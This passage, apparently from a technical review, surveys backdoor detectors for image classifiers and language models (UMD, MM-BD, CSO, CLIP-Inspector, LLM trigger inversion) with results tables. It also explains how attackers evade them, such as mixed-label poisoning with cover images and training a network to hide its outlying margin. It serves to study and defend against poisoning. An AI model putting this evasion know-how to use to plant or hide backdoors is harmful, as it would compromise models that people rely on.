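If patterns transfer both ways for 70% of pairs, one way for 20% and neither way for 10%, ET is 0.8. If those figures are 5%, 20% and 75%, ET is 0.15. ET is therefore above the threshold of ½ exactly when transfer both ways is more common than no transfer. The threshold does not depend on picture size or network design.

The theory supports this threshold but doesn't prove that it always works. Xiang and colleagues prove that P_both approaches 0 as the patterns approach the smallest possible size, and that ET equals 1 if the trigger always works and is no larger than the search's margin of error. The first result requires a margin of error close to zero, but the second requires one at least as large as the trigger. For realistic searches, the evidence that clean classes stay below ½ comes mainly from tests on clean networks. In six of these networks, Xiang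 and colleagues looked for patterns that worked on two pictures at once. For most of the 300 pairs they tried, the shared pattern had to be larger than the pattern either picture needed alone.

The detector uses 20 clean pictures per class. For each picture, it searches repeatedly from random starting points for patterns that change the picture's classification, and records which other pictures' classifications those patterns also change. It stops when four further searches add no new pictures, then calculates the share of other pictures recorded. It averages these shares over all pictures. The detector judges each class separately, so it can identify both as targets.

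Xiang and colleagues built two-class tasks from six image collections and used a threshold of ½ throughout. They used PT-RED's search on networks with additive triggers and Neural Cleanse's search on networks with patches.

| Version | Attacked networks fully identified | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for additive patterns | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Search for patches | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

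"Fully identified" means the detector found every target class. These are strong results for a problem that outlier tests cannot address, but each version was tested only on the kind of trigger it searches for. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to run both versions and would get false alarms from either. The detector no longer compares classes, but it still depends on trigger inversion and on that method's assumptions about how the attacker inserts the trigger.

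The method extends to more classes by treating all classes except the suspected target as one class. The highest ET ranged from 0.65 to 0.99 in nine networks with one to three attacks each, and was at most 0.27 in three clean networks.

### UMD: comparing pairs of classes

An all-to-all attack on ten classes leaves no clean class, but it uses only ten of the 90 possible pairs of source and target. UMD, which Xiang and colleagues designed to detect attacks with any arrangement of sources and targets, uses the other 80 pairs for comparison. The difficulty is identifying which pairs belong to the attack.

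UMD runs trigger inversion for every pair of source and target classes. It then adds the trigger recovered for one pair, such as cat to dog, to pictures from the source class of another pair, such as truck to ship. The share of trucks that the network then classifies as ships is the transferability from the first pair to the second. If both pairs belong to an attack with a single trigger, inversion should recover similar patterns for them, and transferability should be high. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the attack and the inversion both succeed perfectly, a trigger recovered from an attacked pair transfers to other attacked pairs at least as well as to clean ones.

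Next, UMD looks for a group of pairs that transfer well to each other and poorly to pairs outside the group. It starts with the two pairs that transfer best and adds one pair at a time, never using the same source class twice. It then keeps the group size with the best separation. This produces a group even when the network is clean, so an anomaly test still has to decide whether the group is suspicious. With z as the size of a recovered trigger, the score is:

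r = (median of 1/z inside the group − median of 1/z outside) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/z outside)

This is the Neural Cleanse index with two changes. The suspects no longer affect the estimate of what is normal, and the median inside the group prevents a single intrinsic backdoor from causing an alarm. The cut-off also rises with the number of values outside the group, so that the largest would exceed it only 5% of the time if they were normally distributed. The cut-off is 2.57 for ten values and 3.22 for the 80 clean pairs of an all-to-all attack.

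The table shows the share of correct verdicts for all-to-all attacks with randomly assigned targets and for clean networks. Imagenette contains larger photographs in ten classes.

| Detector | All-to-all: CIFAR-10 | All-to-all: GTSRB | All-to-all: Imagenette | Clean: CIFAR-10 | Clean: GTSRB | Clean: Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30% | 35% | 15% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| PT-RED | 45% | 55% | 0% | 70% | 20% | 80% |
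| UMD | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

On GTSRB, PT-RED flagged 80% of the clean networks and only 55% of the attacked ones, so its alarms were not evidence of an attack. UMD was far better at detecting attacks, but it flagged 10% to 20% of clean networks at a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

In another experiment, the grouping step reduced false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues applied an outlier test directly to the trigger sizes of all 90 pairs in CIFAR-10 networks, it flagged all ten clean networks. A version that used transferability without grouping flagged six, and the full method flagged one. Among 90 pairs, a clean network will often have a few with unusually small triggers (intrinsic backdoors), but these pairs are less likely to form a group that shares one trigger.

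The grouping can still be wrong if the recovered triggers contain ordinary features of the target class, because such features work on pictures from many sources. Xiang and colleagues found that this happens more often when the search uses many pictures, so UMD uses only 10 or 20 per class, depending on the search.

UMD has the same limits as trigger inversion. To cover both additive and patch triggers, Xiang and colleagues ran it once with PT-RED's search and once with Neural Cleanse's, and flagged a network if either run detected a backdoor. For blended triggers, they searched in the network's internal features instead, and UMD detected 90% of attacks. It detected only six of ten clean-label attacks. The number of searches also grows quickly with the number of classes, from 90 for ten classes to 1,806 for the 43 classes of GTSRB.

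The standard version of UMD assumes that all attacked pairs share one trigger. For networks with three triggers, each with its own target, Xiang and colleagues had it select several groups in turn. It found 28 of 30 triggers but also selected two false groups. Selecting several groups would not help with the all-to-all attacks in the MM-BD experiments, because every pair had a separate trigger and so there is no shared pattern to group by. Wang and colleagues found that a margin threshold works well against those attacks, provided the defender has some way to set it.

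## How MM-BD performed in its authors' experiments

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests of MM-BD on four image datasets, each with a different architecture: ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 for TinyImageNet and MobileNet for the GTSRB traffic signs. They kept the p-value threshold at 0.05 throughout. As before, a backdoored network counts as detected only if MM-BD also identifies the right target class.

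### Standard attacks

The attacks used five triggers. The chessboard trigger brightens every second pixel by 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the one-pixel trigger brightens a single pixel by 75. The other three are patches, usually 3 by 3 pixels. The BadNets patch is random noise, another patch is a single colour, and the blended patch mixes noise into the picture at 20% strength.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues added between 500 and 2,000 poisoned images to the training set, or roughly 1% to 4% of its size. These images came from either one source class or all nine non-target classes. Each kind of attack succeeded at least 91% of the time on average, and the attacked networks' accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.6 percentage points of clean networks' accuracy.

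| Trigger (CIFAR-10) | Poisoned pictures | Detected, one source class | Detected, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 2,000 | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| One pixel | 1,000 | 83.3% | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 500 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 500 | 76.7% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 1,000 | 86.7% | 100% |

Each percentage is based on 30 networks, so MM-BD detected 274 of 300 backdoored networks. It correctly identified 26 of 30 clean networks as clean (86.7%). Wang and colleagues mention generating only ten attacks per condition, so some of the 30 networks may share an attack, which would make the percentages less certain than they look.

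Wang and colleagues conclude that MM-BD works for any number of source classes, but it worked better on attacks with nine source classes, where it detected 147 of 150 networks, than on attacks with one, where it detected 127 of 150. The search never uses pictures from a source class, so the difference must come from what the networks learned. One possible explanation is that, with a single source class, some third class may keep the target's margin down, which is the gap in the 2τ argument. A weak attack does not explain the lowest detection rate, 76.7%, because that attack succeeded 97.8% of the time.

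On the other datasets, all attacks used several source classes. CIFAR-100 and GTSRB have too few images per class for an attack from a single source class to succeed. Wang and colleagues tried only one trigger on TinyImageNet because training took so long. Asterisks mark results from ten networks instead of 30.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 60%* | not tested | 73.3% |
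| One pixel | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| BadNets patch | 100% | 90%* | 100%* |
| Single-colour patch | 90% | not tested | 86.7% |
| Blended patch | 100%* | not tested | 100% |
| Clean networks passed | 100% | 100%* | 90% |

MM-BD detected the chessboard attack least often on both CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. The CIFAR-100 result appears only in the paper's appendix, because the main comparison covers just some of the attacks.

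An experiment on repairing networks suggests why the chessboard trigger is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues also developed a method that caps each neuron's response, setting the caps just high enough to preserve accuracy on clean pictures. With 20 clean pictures per class, it lowered the success rate of BadNets attacks with nine source classes from 99.9% to 1.8%, but the rate for the chessboard stayed at 99.5%. They found that the chessboard raises neurons' responses only slightly above the levels that clean pictures produce, and they suggest that it works through small changes in many neurons. MM-BD looks for the consequences of unusually strong responses, so it may also have more trouble detecting a backdoor that doesn't produce them.

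### Running time

MM-BD took 27 seconds on average to check a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 50 seconds for ABS and 308 for Neural Cleanse. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, MM-BD took a little over eight minutes and Neural Cleanse more than three hours. MM-BD runs 30 searches per class, and these averaged less than a tenth of a second each on both datasets. Its running time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of classes, and checking a network with 1,000 classes of TinyImageNet-sized images would take around 40 minutes.

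### Attacks that are harder to detect

Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BD against four more advanced attacks on CIFAR-10: the clean-label attack and WaNet's warps, both described earlier, the input-aware attack, and the label-smoothed attack. In the input-aware attack, a second network generates a different trigger for each picture. The attacker trains this network together with the classifier so that one picture's trigger does not work on another. The label-smoothed attack uses several triggers and changes the labels of only some poisoned pictures, so each trigger has a limited effect alone but together they reliably activate the backdoor.

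| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Networks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 0.4% | 11.3% | 1 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 65.1% | 6 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 6% | 88.3% | 8 of 10 |
| Clean-label | 25% | 94.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Input-aware | 10% | 99.4% | 8 of 10 |
| WaNet's warps | 10% | 96.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.16% | 81.5% | 1 of 1 |
| Label-smoothed | 0.4% | 97.0% | 1 of 1 |
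| Label-smoothed | 1% | 99.9% | 1 of 1 |

The clean-label rates must be shares of the target class, since that class makes up only a tenth of the training set. They correspond to 20, 75, 300 and 1,250 pictures.

MM-BD detected 18 of the 20 networks attacked with warps or input-aware triggers. No fixed patch or added pattern reproduces either attack, so this is good evidence that MM-BD does not depend on a particular embedding function. However, the samples are small. Eight detections out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%, and the label-smoothed results come from only three networks. MM-BD also detected all five networks trained with differential privacy, in which the attack succeeded 87.6% of the time.

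The clean-label results show that when a trigger barely changes a network's outputs, the attack succeeds less often and the target class stands out less, because both depend on the size of the shift. In the four-pixel example, the trigger shifted the difference between C's logit and the others by 8, which easily exceeded the correct class's usual lead of 4 and raised C's maximum margin to 12. Suppose a weaker trigger adds only 1 to C's logit and subtracts 0.5 from the others. The shift is then 1.5, so the trigger changes the classification only of pictures in which the correct class leads by less than 1.5. C's maximum margin is 5.5, compared with 4 for A and B.

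MM-BD missed nine of ten networks at the lowest poisoning rate, but this matters little because the attack hardly works at that rate. It is more worrying that MM-BD missed four of ten networks at the next rate, where the trigger works two times in three, which may be enough for an attacker. Wang and colleagues state that the maximum margin reveals attacks with a sufficiently high success rate, and note that MM-BD detected at least eight in ten networks whenever the success rate was above 80%.

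A high attack success rate doesn't guarantee detection, though, as the chessboard attacks on CIFAR-100 show. The success rate measures how often the target class gets the highest score, but not by how much. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that an effective backdoor can leave a signal too weak to detect when the poisoning rate is low.

### Attackers who control training

An attacker who controls the whole training process and knows how MM-BD works can defeat it. Wang and colleagues showed this by training networks to keep the backdoor without producing an outlying margin. In their most effective version, the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time, and MM-BD gave the network a p-value of 0.34, far above the detection threshold. The network classified 88.75% of clean pictures correctly, about three percentage points less than an ordinary network.

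The additional training took 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for ordinary training. A faster version took 62 minutes but reduced the attack's success rate more. Nearly eleven hours of computing is not much for someone who intends to distribute a backdoored network widely, although Wang and colleagues present the added time as an obstacle. The need to control training is a more important limit, because it excludes attackers who can only insert pictures into someone else's training set.

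The repair method reduced the attack's success rate to an average of 2.3% on networks from the version that needs less computation. But a user has no reason to repair a network that has passed the test.

The conference reviewers listed the lack of robustness to such attackers as their first concern, ahead of the false alarms on datasets with few classes. They also noted concurrent work on the sensitivity of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this work also attributes backdoors to overfitting, but its defence needs the training data. The reviewers recommended the paper for its simple approach, extensive experiments and better results than existing detectors.

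### Commercial interests and outside tests

Wang and colleagues had a commercial interest in the method as well as an academic one. Their paper lists affiliations with Pennsylvania State University and Anomalee Inc., a company in the same town, and acknowledges a small-business grant from the US National Science Foundation. The grant provided $255,391 between April 2022 and June 2023 for the "first commercial prototype" of a service that certifies networks against backdoors. Anomalee also owns a patent application, *Post-Training Detection and Identification of Backdoor-Poisoning Attacks* (2021), which names Miller and Kesidis as the inventors.

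All of this makes tests by other researchers more valuable, especially on other network designs, though it doesn't make the results wrong. *ArcGen* (2025), which presents a competing detector, reports an AUC for MM-BD between 0.47 and 0.94 on ImageNet classifiers with BadNets triggers, depending on the network design. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

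### Speech and point clouds

MM-BD judged all 20 of the spoken-command networks correctly. These networks take recordings of 8,000 numbers each. The trigger in Wang and colleagues' attack replaced 40 of those numbers, or 0.5% of the recording, and worked 99.4% of the time.

MM-BD missed three of the ten backdoored point-cloud networks. The attacks on point clouds succeeded 99.0% of the time, so weak triggers do not explain the misses. The suspected intrinsic backdoors could cause misses as well as false alarms, because a large margin for a class other than the attack's target makes the target stand out less.

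### CLIP-Inspector: a margin search with a bounded trigger

CLIP is a model that converts pictures and text into vectors and compares them. To classify a picture, it chooses the class whose written description has the vector most similar to the picture's. In prompt tuning, a company adapts CLIP to a new task by training only a small additional network, which adjusts the descriptions for each picture. An outside provider that does this work can plant a backdoor in the small network without changing CLIP.

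*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin objective to look for such backdoors. For each class, it searches for one pattern that raises the class's average margin when added to 1,000 unlabelled pictures unrelated to the task. The pattern may change each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. The method then measures how often the pattern works on other pictures and how large the margins became, combines the two into a score, and flags the network if any class's score is at least two standard deviations above the mean.

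This is trigger inversion with a margin objective, so it assumes a bounded trigger, which MM-BD does not. But it searches for a change that works on many pictures, which is closer to what a backdoor does than a single extreme input is.

Jindal and colleagues tested the detector on one clean network and four backdoored ones for each of ten tasks. It classified 47 of the 50 correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. Flagging every network would have been correct for 40 of the 50. The false positive rate is uncertain because only ten networks were clean, one of which the detector flagged. Despite the limit on pixel changes, the detector also found other kinds of trigger, identifying the target class in all ten networks with blended triggers and in eight of ten with warps.

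They also compared three objectives on networks backdoored with one of the attacks. Patterns found by maximising the margin caused the networks to assign 91.1% of pictures to the true target class, compared with 81.5% for cross-entropy and 77.7% for the target's logit alone. For the other classes, the margin patterns had the lowest average success rate, at 4.6%. This supports using margins rather than logits, though in a quite different setting from MM-BD's.

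All three errors occurred on tasks where the network had trouble telling the classes apart: one false alarm on aircraft models and two missed backdoors, on textures and satellite pictures. When Jindal and colleagues trained backdoors to respond only to a nearly exact copy of the trigger, the detector still found them, and the attack's success rate fell by 30 to 40% on average.

### Why text resists gradient search

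A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. A search can't approach a token such as "seriously" in small steps, as it can with a pixel's brightness. A gradient search can change the embeddings, but it will usually end at vectors that don't correspond to any token. Trying every combination is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences.

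*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), co-written by two of MM-BD's developers, builds triggers one token at a time. Its method scores every single token, keeps the best 20, extends each with further tokens in every possible order, and again keeps the best 20. A candidate scores higher if it produces a large margin for the suspected target class, and lower if its internal features resemble those of ordinary texts from that class.

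The experiments tested MM-BD on ten small FLAN-T5 models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Five had a backdoor that made them label negative reviews positive when the phrase "Tell me seriously." was present. In all five, "seriously" ranked among the top five tokens, and the detection scores separated the attacked class from every other class. But no threshold was chosen in advance, and ten models are too few to estimate error rates.

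A larger study, *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows that the penalty is essential. It measures the margin as the probability of the suspected target class minus that of the correct class, averaged over clean texts with a candidate trigger added. In one backdoored FLAN-T5 model, the tokens with the largest margins for the positive class included "Effective" and "infectious", while "seriously" ranked 830th. Words that express a positive opinion push any model toward the positive class, so they outrank the trigger.

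The best three-token sequence had a margin of 0.9990 in the backdoored model and 0.9967 in a clean one, and the true trigger had 0.9883. Probabilities compress large differences, but if the margins were the same for every review, ordinary words would still have larger margins than the trigger in logits, at about 7.6 and 6.4 compared with 5.1.

The improved penalty measures the direction in which a candidate moves the model's internal features. It is high if the candidate moves them from the region of negative reviews towards that of positive ones, as ordinary positive words do. With this penalty, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell from first to 2,354th.

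Li and colleagues then tested four language models on film reviews and on questions sorted into seven topics, using the phrase and a rare token, "mb", as triggers. One version of their detector searches over real tokens, and the other uses gradients to search over embeddings. Adding up the results for all eight combinations of model and task gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged |
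|---|---|---|
| Margin without penalty | 14 of 480 | 76 of 80 |
| Margin with penalty, over tokens | 448 of 480 | 5 of 80 |
| Margin with penalty, over embeddings | 412 of 480 | 10 of 80 |

A large margin alone therefore did not indicate a backdoor in these models. The version with the penalty needs 50 clean examples, which MM-BD did not need, and the defender must also choose the strength of the penalty. To do this, the defender plants a known backdoor in copies of the suspect model and adjusts the detector until it finds that backdoor without flagging too many clean copies. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, searching over tokens took 1,400 minutes. Searching over embeddings took 20 minutes but does not recover the trigger.

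The penalty can also hide a trigger made of words typical of the target class. Both versions missed all ten models with one such two-word trigger, although they detected most or all of the models with a one-word trigger of this kind. Using such words made the backdoor less precise. Other positive words activated it 42% of the time at the median, compared with 13% in models with the neutral phrase. All these tests used language models that answer with one token from a fixed list. Models that write free text have no such list of classes to compare, and Li and colleagues leave them to future work.

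## Class subspace orthogonalization: separating a weak trigger from a strong class

The penalty that made margin searches work on language models comes from class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), an earlier method for image classifiers. Yang and colleagues released CSO in December 2025 and published it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It addresses two weaknesses of MM-BD. First, a weak trigger may add too little to the target class's margin to make that class stand out. Second, a class with very distinctive features can reach a large margin without any trigger, which may cause a false alarm in a clean network or hide the target class in a backdoored one.

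### A target hidden behind a stronger class

The four-pixel classifier shows the second weakness if class B has a much stronger feature than the other classes. The target is still C, the trigger is still pixel d, and A is the only source class.

| Class | Logit | Maximum margin | Maximum margin without the class's own pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4a − 2d | 4 | 0 |
| B | 13b − 2d | 13 | 0 |
| C | 4c + 6d | 12 | 8 |

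The classifier still labels a triggered picture of A as C. A triggered picture of B has a logit of 11 for B and 6 for C, so the classifier labels it B. But B has the largest maximum margin, so if MM-BD detected a backdoor at all, it would wrongly identify B as the target class.

The last column shows the effect of keeping each class's own pixel dark during the search. A and B then cannot score higher than the other classes, while C can still reach a margin of 8 through the trigger. The restriction also helps when the trigger is weak, reducing the maximum margins in the earlier example from 4, 4 and 5.5 to 0, 0 and 1.5.

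Strong ordinary features also cause false alarms in trigger inversion. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) found that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in one round of the TrojAI backdoor detection competition had natural features that were hard to distinguish from planted triggers. In another clean network, a small patch showing the eye and beak of a junco made the network classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. After the search, EX-RAY compares the features that the recovered trigger changes with the features that separate the two classes, and dismisses the alarm if the two sets mostly overlap. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms raised by ABS, but it increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. A filter applied after the search can't recover a backdoor that the search missed, so CSO changes the search itself.

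### The linear argument

Yang and colleagues motivate CSO with the linear classifier described earlier, in which each class's weights are a weighted sum of its training pictures. The target class's sum also includes a triggered picture b, multiplied by a positive number α. CSO searches for the input y of length 1 that gives class k the largest logit, with the added condition that y is perpendicular to every clean training picture of class k.

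For a class that is not the target, this condition reduces the logit to zero, because the weights consist entirely of pictures that y must be perpendicular to. For the target, the clean pictures drop out in the same way and leave only the triggered one:

largest logit of t = length of the part of α·b that is perpendicular to all clean pictures of t

Suppose inputs have three coordinates and clean images from the target class vary only in the first two. If α·b is (3, 0, 4), its perpendicular part is (0, 0, 4) and the largest logit is 4. If α·b is (3, 4, 0), it has no perpendicular part, so the largest logit is 0 and the statistic shows no trace of the backdoor.

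The argument therefore assumes that the triggered picture lies outside the span of the target class's clean pictures, meaning no weighted sum of them reproduces it. Yang and colleagues consider this reasonable because a triggered picture is a modified picture of another class. The assumption is hard to defend for raw pixels, because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class but only 3,072 colour values per picture. One class's pictures can therefore span the whole space, leaving no input perpendicular to all of them. The assumption is more plausible for a network's internal features if a few directions describe each class.

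The exact zeros also depend on the simplified formula for the weights. Ordinary training subtracts pictures of other classes from a class's weights as well, so a search can still raise that class's logit somewhat by moving away from those pictures.

Detectors for other systems depend on similar assumptions. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin et al., 2026) tested a linear detector on learned controllers for mobile phone networks. The detector did no better than chance when the trigger lay in the same directions as the legitimate signal, although a nonlinear classifier could still separate the two perfectly.

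### Masks and penalties in a deep network

A deep network has no fixed list of pixels that belong to each class, so CSO has to estimate each class's features from clean pictures. It splits the network into a part g, which computes the features up to the last convolutional layer, and the remaining layers h. For each class t, it then does the following:

1. Take ten clean pictures x of the class and find a mask v, with values between 0 and 1, that minimises ℓ(t, h(g(x) ⊙ v)) − ℓ(t, h(g(x) ⊙ (1 − v))). The mask should keep the features the network needs to recognise the class and leave out the rest.
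2. Search for the input z that maximises the margin of t minus λ · C(z). The penalty C(z) measures how closely the features of z resemble the masked features of the ten clean pictures.
3. Record the margin of t at that input, without the penalty, and pass it to MM-BD's anomaly test.

C(z) is an average of cosine similarities. The cosine similarity of two feature vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in opposing directions. CSO counts negative values as 0, since otherwise the search could improve its objective by making z as unlike the class as possible. Without this step, detection of one-to-one BadNets patches on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 70%.

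Yang and colleagues set the weight λ to 400 for the margin search, so lowering the average similarity by 0.1 improves the search objective as much as raising the margin by 40. The penalty strongly discourages ordinary features but, unlike the perpendicularity condition in the linear case, doesn't forbid them.

CSO uses the same mask formula as BTI-DBF, which separates ordinary features from backdoor features, but fits a separate mask for each class. Each mask can therefore also grow until it keeps every feature, the flaw that *BAN* identifies in BTI-DBF. This is probably less harmful in CSO, because it would still penalise inputs that resemble the class as a whole. Separate masks help, particularly with the mixed-label attack described below. When Yang and colleagues used one mask for all classes, detection of the BadNets-patch version of that attack fell from 70% to 36%.

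### Detection at the lowest workable poisoning rates

Yang and colleagues looked for the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. A BadNets patch needed only 50 mislabelled images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, compared with 500 in the MM-BD experiments. They trained ten clean networks, plus ten backdoored networks for each attack. They ran every detector five times on each network with different random seeds, and counted a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class.

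The table gives the results for one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10. In the last attack, Bpp, the trigger is a reduction in the number of colour levels in the picture.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
| One pixel | 3% | 68% | 100% |
| Blended patch | 2% | 52% | 84% |
| WaNet's warps | 5% | 0% | 20% |
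| Input-aware | 3% | 10% | 48% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Clean networks passed | 0% | 86% | 96% |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs on only ten networks, and runs on the same network tend to agree, so differences of a few points mean little. The improvements of 30 points or more are harder to attribute to chance. CSO also reduced false alarms from seven runs to two. A looser alarm threshold would have increased both detections and false alarms, so the penalty evidently helps separate backdoored networks from clean ones.

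The three attacks at the bottom of the attack list remain hard to detect. WaNet's one-to-one backdoor succeeded 91% of the time, yet MM-BD with CSO missed it in four out of five runs. The same trigger was much easier to detect in all-to-one attacks, which MM-BD caught in 90% of runs without CSO and 88% with it. For patches, chessboards and single pixels, MM-BD without CSO detected at least 82% of all-to-one attacks, so there was little room for improvement.

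Yang and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to low poisoning rates. When they raised the poisoning rate to 10% in all-to-one attacks, MM-BD with CSO detected 88% of Bpp backdoors, up from 36% at a 1% poisoning rate, and all clean-label backdoors, up from 76% at 5%.

CSO also helped on other data, though less evenly. On GTSRB traffic signs, with seven source classes and one target, it raised detection of chessboards from 18% to 80% and of blended patches from 52% to 100%. On 40 classes of TinyImageNet, it raised chessboard detection from 18% to 68%. Clean networks passed in 86% of runs on GTSRB and 88% on TinyImageNet, each ten points more than without CSO. The corresponding false alarm rates of 14% and 12% are still high for a test with a nominal rate of 5%.

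### Mixed-label poisoning

When an attacker poisons pictures from a single source class, the trigger usually affects other classes too. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, measured this on GTSRB by putting a trigger on 200 pictures of one sign and mislabelling them as the target class. The trigger then sent 55% of pictures from all classes to the target, along with 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class. The network had evidently learned to respond to the trigger alone, so the target's margin is easy to raise from any starting image.

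An attacker can prevent this by also putting the trigger on pictures from uninvolved classes and leaving their labels correct. The network then has to detect both the trigger and the source class. Tang and colleagues called these correctly labelled pictures cover images. When cover images made up 0.1% of the training data and mislabelled pictures made up 2%, the trigger worked on 97% of source-class pictures and only 12% of others. Yang and colleagues present essentially the same method as a new attack, mixed-label poisoning, and use it as a harder test for detectors.

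The four-pixel example shows why it is harder. We return to the version in which every class has an ordinary feature worth 4, and add a hidden unit with the output u = max(0, a + d − 1). Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so u reaches 1 only when a and d are both fully bright. The unit therefore responds to a triggered picture of A but not to the trigger alone. The logits are 4a − 2u, 4b − 2u and 4c + 6u.

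A triggered picture of A still gives C a lead of 4, so the attack is as strong as before. But to use the trigger, the search for C now has to brighten a, which also raises A's logit. C's maximum margin falls from 12 to 8, compared with 4 for A and B. If the search can't use each class's own pixel, C reaches 4 and A and B reach 0. The penalty still exposes the target, but the gap is half as large as in the original example.

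Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of mislabelled and correctly labelled triggered pictures. They measured collateral damage, the share of triggered pictures from uninvolved classes that the network assigns to the target class. The table compares ordinary and mixed-label versions of their one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | Collateral damage, ordinary / mixed | MM-BD, ordinary / mixed | MM-BD with CSO, ordinary / mixed |
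|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 54% / 25% | 66% / 40% | 96% / 70% |
| Chessboard | 58% / 24% | 32% / 0% | 78% / 66% |
| One pixel | 36% / 4% | 68% / 20% | 100% / 94% |
| Blended patch | 42% / 6% | 52% / 12% | 84% / 78% |

All the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Mixed labels greatly reduced MM-BD's detections, but adding CSO preserved most of them for three of the four triggers. MM-BD with CSO caught 94% of the mixed-label one-pixel attacks, so low collateral damage does not by itself make a backdoor undetectable. It may still help explain the poor results on WaNet and Bpp, whose one-to-one backdoors had collateral damage of only 4% and 3% even without cover images.

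The attacker can evade detection more often by adding more correctly labelled pictures. With the mislabelled BadNets pictures fixed at 50, raising the number of correctly labelled ones from 50 to 150 reduced detection by MM-BD with CSO from 70% to 46%, while the attack's success rate fell only from 92% to 89%. CSO was also much less effective on other network designs. MM-BD with CSO detected 36% of mixed-label BadNets attacks on VGG-16 networks and 20% on vision transformers, although MM-BD alone detected none.

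The attacker only needs to insert pictures into the training set. In this respect the attack is more worrying than the earlier one that defeated MM-BD, where the attacker had to control training.

### The same penalty in other detectors

CSO can be added to any detector that optimises a score for each class. Yang and colleagues tried it with Neural Cleanse and PT-RED. In both, it penalises recovered triggers that make images resemble the suspected target class. On one-to-one attacks, CSO raised Neural Cleanse's detection of one-pixel triggers from 78% to 96% and PT-RED's detection of input-aware triggers from 40% to 60%.

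These detectors can still fail when they assume the wrong embedding function. PT-RED detected 10% of one-to-one BadNets attacks without the CSO penalty and 12% with it. The penalty helped more against all-to-one BadNets attacks, raising PT-RED's detection rate from 0% to 54%. Neural Cleanse still raised many false alarms with the penalty. On TinyImageNet, it correctly passed clean networks in 10% of runs without the penalty and 28% with it. It named the right target in every BadNets run on that dataset, but its alarms are poor evidence of a backdoor because it also flags most clean networks.

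The same tests included UNICORN and BTI-DBF, which learn the trigger's embedding function. Yang and colleagues counted a network as backdoored if any trigger recovered by UNICORN worked on more than 90% of images. This rule flagged clean CIFAR-10 networks in 48% of runs, so UNICORN's flexible search often found triggers this effective in networks where none had been planted. UNICORN detected 54% of all-to-one BadNets attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with the 95% its developers had reported at 5%.

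BTI-DBF always outputs a target class, so Yang and colleagues had to add an alarm threshold. With a strict threshold, it passed 40% of clean CIFAR-10 runs and detected 12% of the same BadNets attacks. With a loose threshold, it passed none of the clean runs and detected 72% of the attacks. Yang and colleagues developed a competing method, and these figures depend partly on the rules they chose.

The linear argument does not require a trigger, because any mislabelled picture outside the span of the target's own pictures leaves a part perpendicular to that span in the target's weights. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) applies this to a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker inserts pictures of an undeclared class and labels them as a known one. For example, an access system might learn to accept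 an intruder's face as a variant of an employee's.

To find the hidden class, the method searches for an input that the network classifies confidently but whose features don't resemble any known class. The test used 90 poisoned and ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, each with one of the ten classes missing from its list of known classes. The AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.58 for MM-BD and 0.60 for Neural Cleanse. The recovered images often showed recognisable traces of the hidden class, such as cross shapes when the class was aeroplanes.

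### Triggers that resemble the target class

CSO cannot help if the penalty suppresses the trigger along with the class's ordinary features. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sensible attacker avoids such triggers. A trigger that makes a network label dogs as cats shouldn't contain catlike features, because they would be out of place in a picture of a dog. But a trigger that looks nothing like the target class to a person can still produce features similar to that class's inside the network.

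Yang and colleagues measured this similarity for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using the same masked cosine similarity that the penalty uses. The table gives the average similarity to clean pictures of the target class in a deep layer. The last column repeats the detection rates of MM-BD with CSO on all-to-one attacks.

| Trigger | Source pictures without trigger | Source pictures with trigger | Other target-class pictures | Detected |
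|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 92% |
| Chessboard | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 100% |
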